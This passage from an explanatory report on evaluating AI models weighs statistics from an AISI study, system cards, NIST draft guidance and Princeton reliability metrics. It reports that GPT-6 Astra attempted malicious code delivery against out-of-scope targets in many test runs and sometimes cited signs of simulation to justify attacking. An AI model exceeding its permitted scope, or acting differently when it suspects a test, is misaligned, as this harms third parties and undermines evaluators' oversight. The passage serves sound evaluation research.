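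Three items on the list are still incomplete. The report gives no error rates for the graders. Its text also doesn't give the total number of runs, which would be about 450, or about 500 if it includes ten scenarios that AISI set apart because they had provoked the most violations in early testing. The text gives no interval for the 29.2% either. With 90 scenarios, a 95% interval for new scenarios written the same way would extend about 4 points on either side if the five runs of each scenario were independent, and about 9 points if all five always had the same outcome.

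GPT-6 Astra therefore attempted these attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in scenarios of this kind with the classifiers off. The 23-point gap is too large for chance in the language model's choice of scenarios to explain. Correcting for a grader with the error rates in the earlier example would change the two rates only to about 32% and 6.5%. The notes GPT-6 Astra received on earlier attempts did not suggest such a plan, so it can arrive at one without being told to.

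AISI designed the scenarios to provoke attacks, and nobody knows how often similar situations arise, so the result doesn't mean GPT-6 Astra would attempt an attack in 29% of real security tasks, let alone in ordinary use. AISI also tested the model without OpenAI's safeguards, which AISI thinks would probably have blocked much of the behaviour.

The cause of the gap between the two models is also uncertain. GPT-6 Astra mentioned signs of a simulation more often than the older models did, and sometimes used them to justify an attack. Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of the increase but can't say how much. They also warn that the model's stated justification may not have been the real reason it attacked. In one case, the model called a 64-character string fake because it had counted only 63 characters.

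The claim about GPT-5.5 is weaker. Souly and colleagues conclude that the behaviour became more common with each of the three models, but they tested GPT-5.5 on a smaller set of scenarios. Even 50 independent runs on that set without an attack would be compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8%, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 6.3%.

On the ten scenarios that had provoked the most violations, GPT-6 Astra attempted to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. AISI then told the model, in one added sentence, that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and the count fell to 4 of 49. A company that gives similarly explicit instructions should expect a lower rate than one that doesn't, though not zero.

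OpenAI's tests ranked the models in the opposite order. GPT-6 Astra received fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulation of internal programming tasks, and OpenAI describes the newer model as "better aligned". Both results can be correct because the tests used different tasks and definitions of failure, but together they don't support a general claim that either model is better aligned. A post on the forum LessWrong, *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, objects strongly to basing claims about alignment on everyday tasks. The objection is fair, but such tasks are still good evidence of how often the model misbehaves on everyday work.

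### Guidance and current practice

NIST released a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to set objectives, choose benchmarks, run the tests, and analyse and report the results. Its recommendations are voluntary. The comment period ended on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

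The draft already covers much of the list above. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft tells evaluators to document their settings, consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages, and qualify their claims. It also distinguishes variation between outputs from variation between questions. However, it focuses on what models can do and leaves evaluators to adapt many of its practices to other kinds of behaviour.

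International guidance has a similar gap. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network for AI measurement, doesn't cover the interpretation of results, adversarial tests of safeguards, or tests of agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to agent tests. Anyone reporting a test like AISI's therefore has to find some of their guidance elsewhere.

The Princeton researchers want the final NIST guide to treat reliability as an objective separate from accuracy. They base their comment on their study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and more than 500 benchmark runs. In the comment, they refer to twelve metrics in four groups but name only eleven.

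| Group | Question | Metrics named |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Outcomes, sequences of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Infrastructure faults, changed environments, reworded prompts |
| Predictability | Can it recognise when it is likely to fail? | Calibration, discrimination, scoring rules for stated confidence |
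| Safety | How serious are its failures? | Compliance with set limits, severity of violations |

The researchers ran each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily from the models of early 2024 to those of late 2025, but a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly. Agents often handled infrastructure faults well but failed when someone reworded the instructions. The study predates the models released in 2026, so it can't show whether this pattern has continued.

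Repeated runs show how failures are spread across tasks, which a failure rate leaves out. A failure rate also leaves out severity, since an answer in the wrong format and a deleted database each count as one failure. To measure severity, researchers had a language model check full transcripts against set rules. On a customer service benchmark, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which the accuracy score would not have revealed.

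The Princeton researchers call all four groups independent of capability. That is doubtful for consistency if consistency means how much outcomes vary between runs. The average of p(1 − p) can't exceed R(1 − R), so a model that rarely fails can't vary much from run to run, and a consistency score has to adjust for this to provide information beyond accuracy. The scores are also averages over benchmark tasks, so they depend on D just as a failure rate does, and they are sensitive to grading errors. When the researchers removed tasks with known errors from the customer service benchmark, predictability scores improved for almost every agent, because the faulty answer key had made correct, confident agents look overconfident.

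Recent system cards meet some of the requirements well. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explains how it collected its difficult prompts and says it tested the model without the product's safeguards. Half the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. For longer attacks, OpenAI reports how the success rate changes with the number of attempts. The card also lists dated corrections. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings, and on 22 September it revised some health results after finding a misconfigured test.

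Other parts of the card are harder to interpret. OpenAI labels the ranges in its jailbreak table simply as 95% confidence intervals, which leaves open whether they cover only those prompts or also new prompts from the same attackers. It warns that scores for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it originally released, so the model's name alone doesn't identify the configuration. It also reports success rates where failure rates would be clearer. Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, a gain of under four points, but the failure rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

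### One number or a table

There are practical reasons to publish a single number. A regulator may need to set a limit, and a buyer comparing ten products can't study ten long tables. Splitting the results by query type also leaves less data for each rate. If evaluators spread 1,000 queries evenly over 20 types and find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% for the whole test but 5.8% for each type. And if they compare two equally good models on 20 types, each at the 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one difference will look significant, and a developer can then advertise the row that most favors its model.

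The case for a table is stronger because readers can calculate an average from it but can't recover the table from an average. If evaluators tested the invented models 1 and 2 on an even mix of ordinary and hard queries and published only the averages, a buyer with very few hard queries would choose model 2, which is worse for that use. With the four separate rates, the buyer would choose model 1.

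Evaluators can avoid most of the drawbacks of a table by choosing a few broad types before they see the results and testing enough queries of each. They can still add a headline number if they say how it weights the types, as in "0.3% on a random sample of September's conversations". They can then check that number against later use, as OpenAI did with its forecasts. If the prompts are harmful, or if future models might memorise them, evaluators can withhold the text and publish only the type and result of each query, so that others can still regroup the results.

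Nobody knows how often AISI's scenarios occur in real use, so the 29.2% average can't be reweighted into a rate for real users. In a case like this, separate rates for each kind of scenario and each wording of the instructions are more useful than the average. Readers can then look for the rates closest to their own situation, and a security company could see how much it might gain by stating the permitted targets more explicitly.
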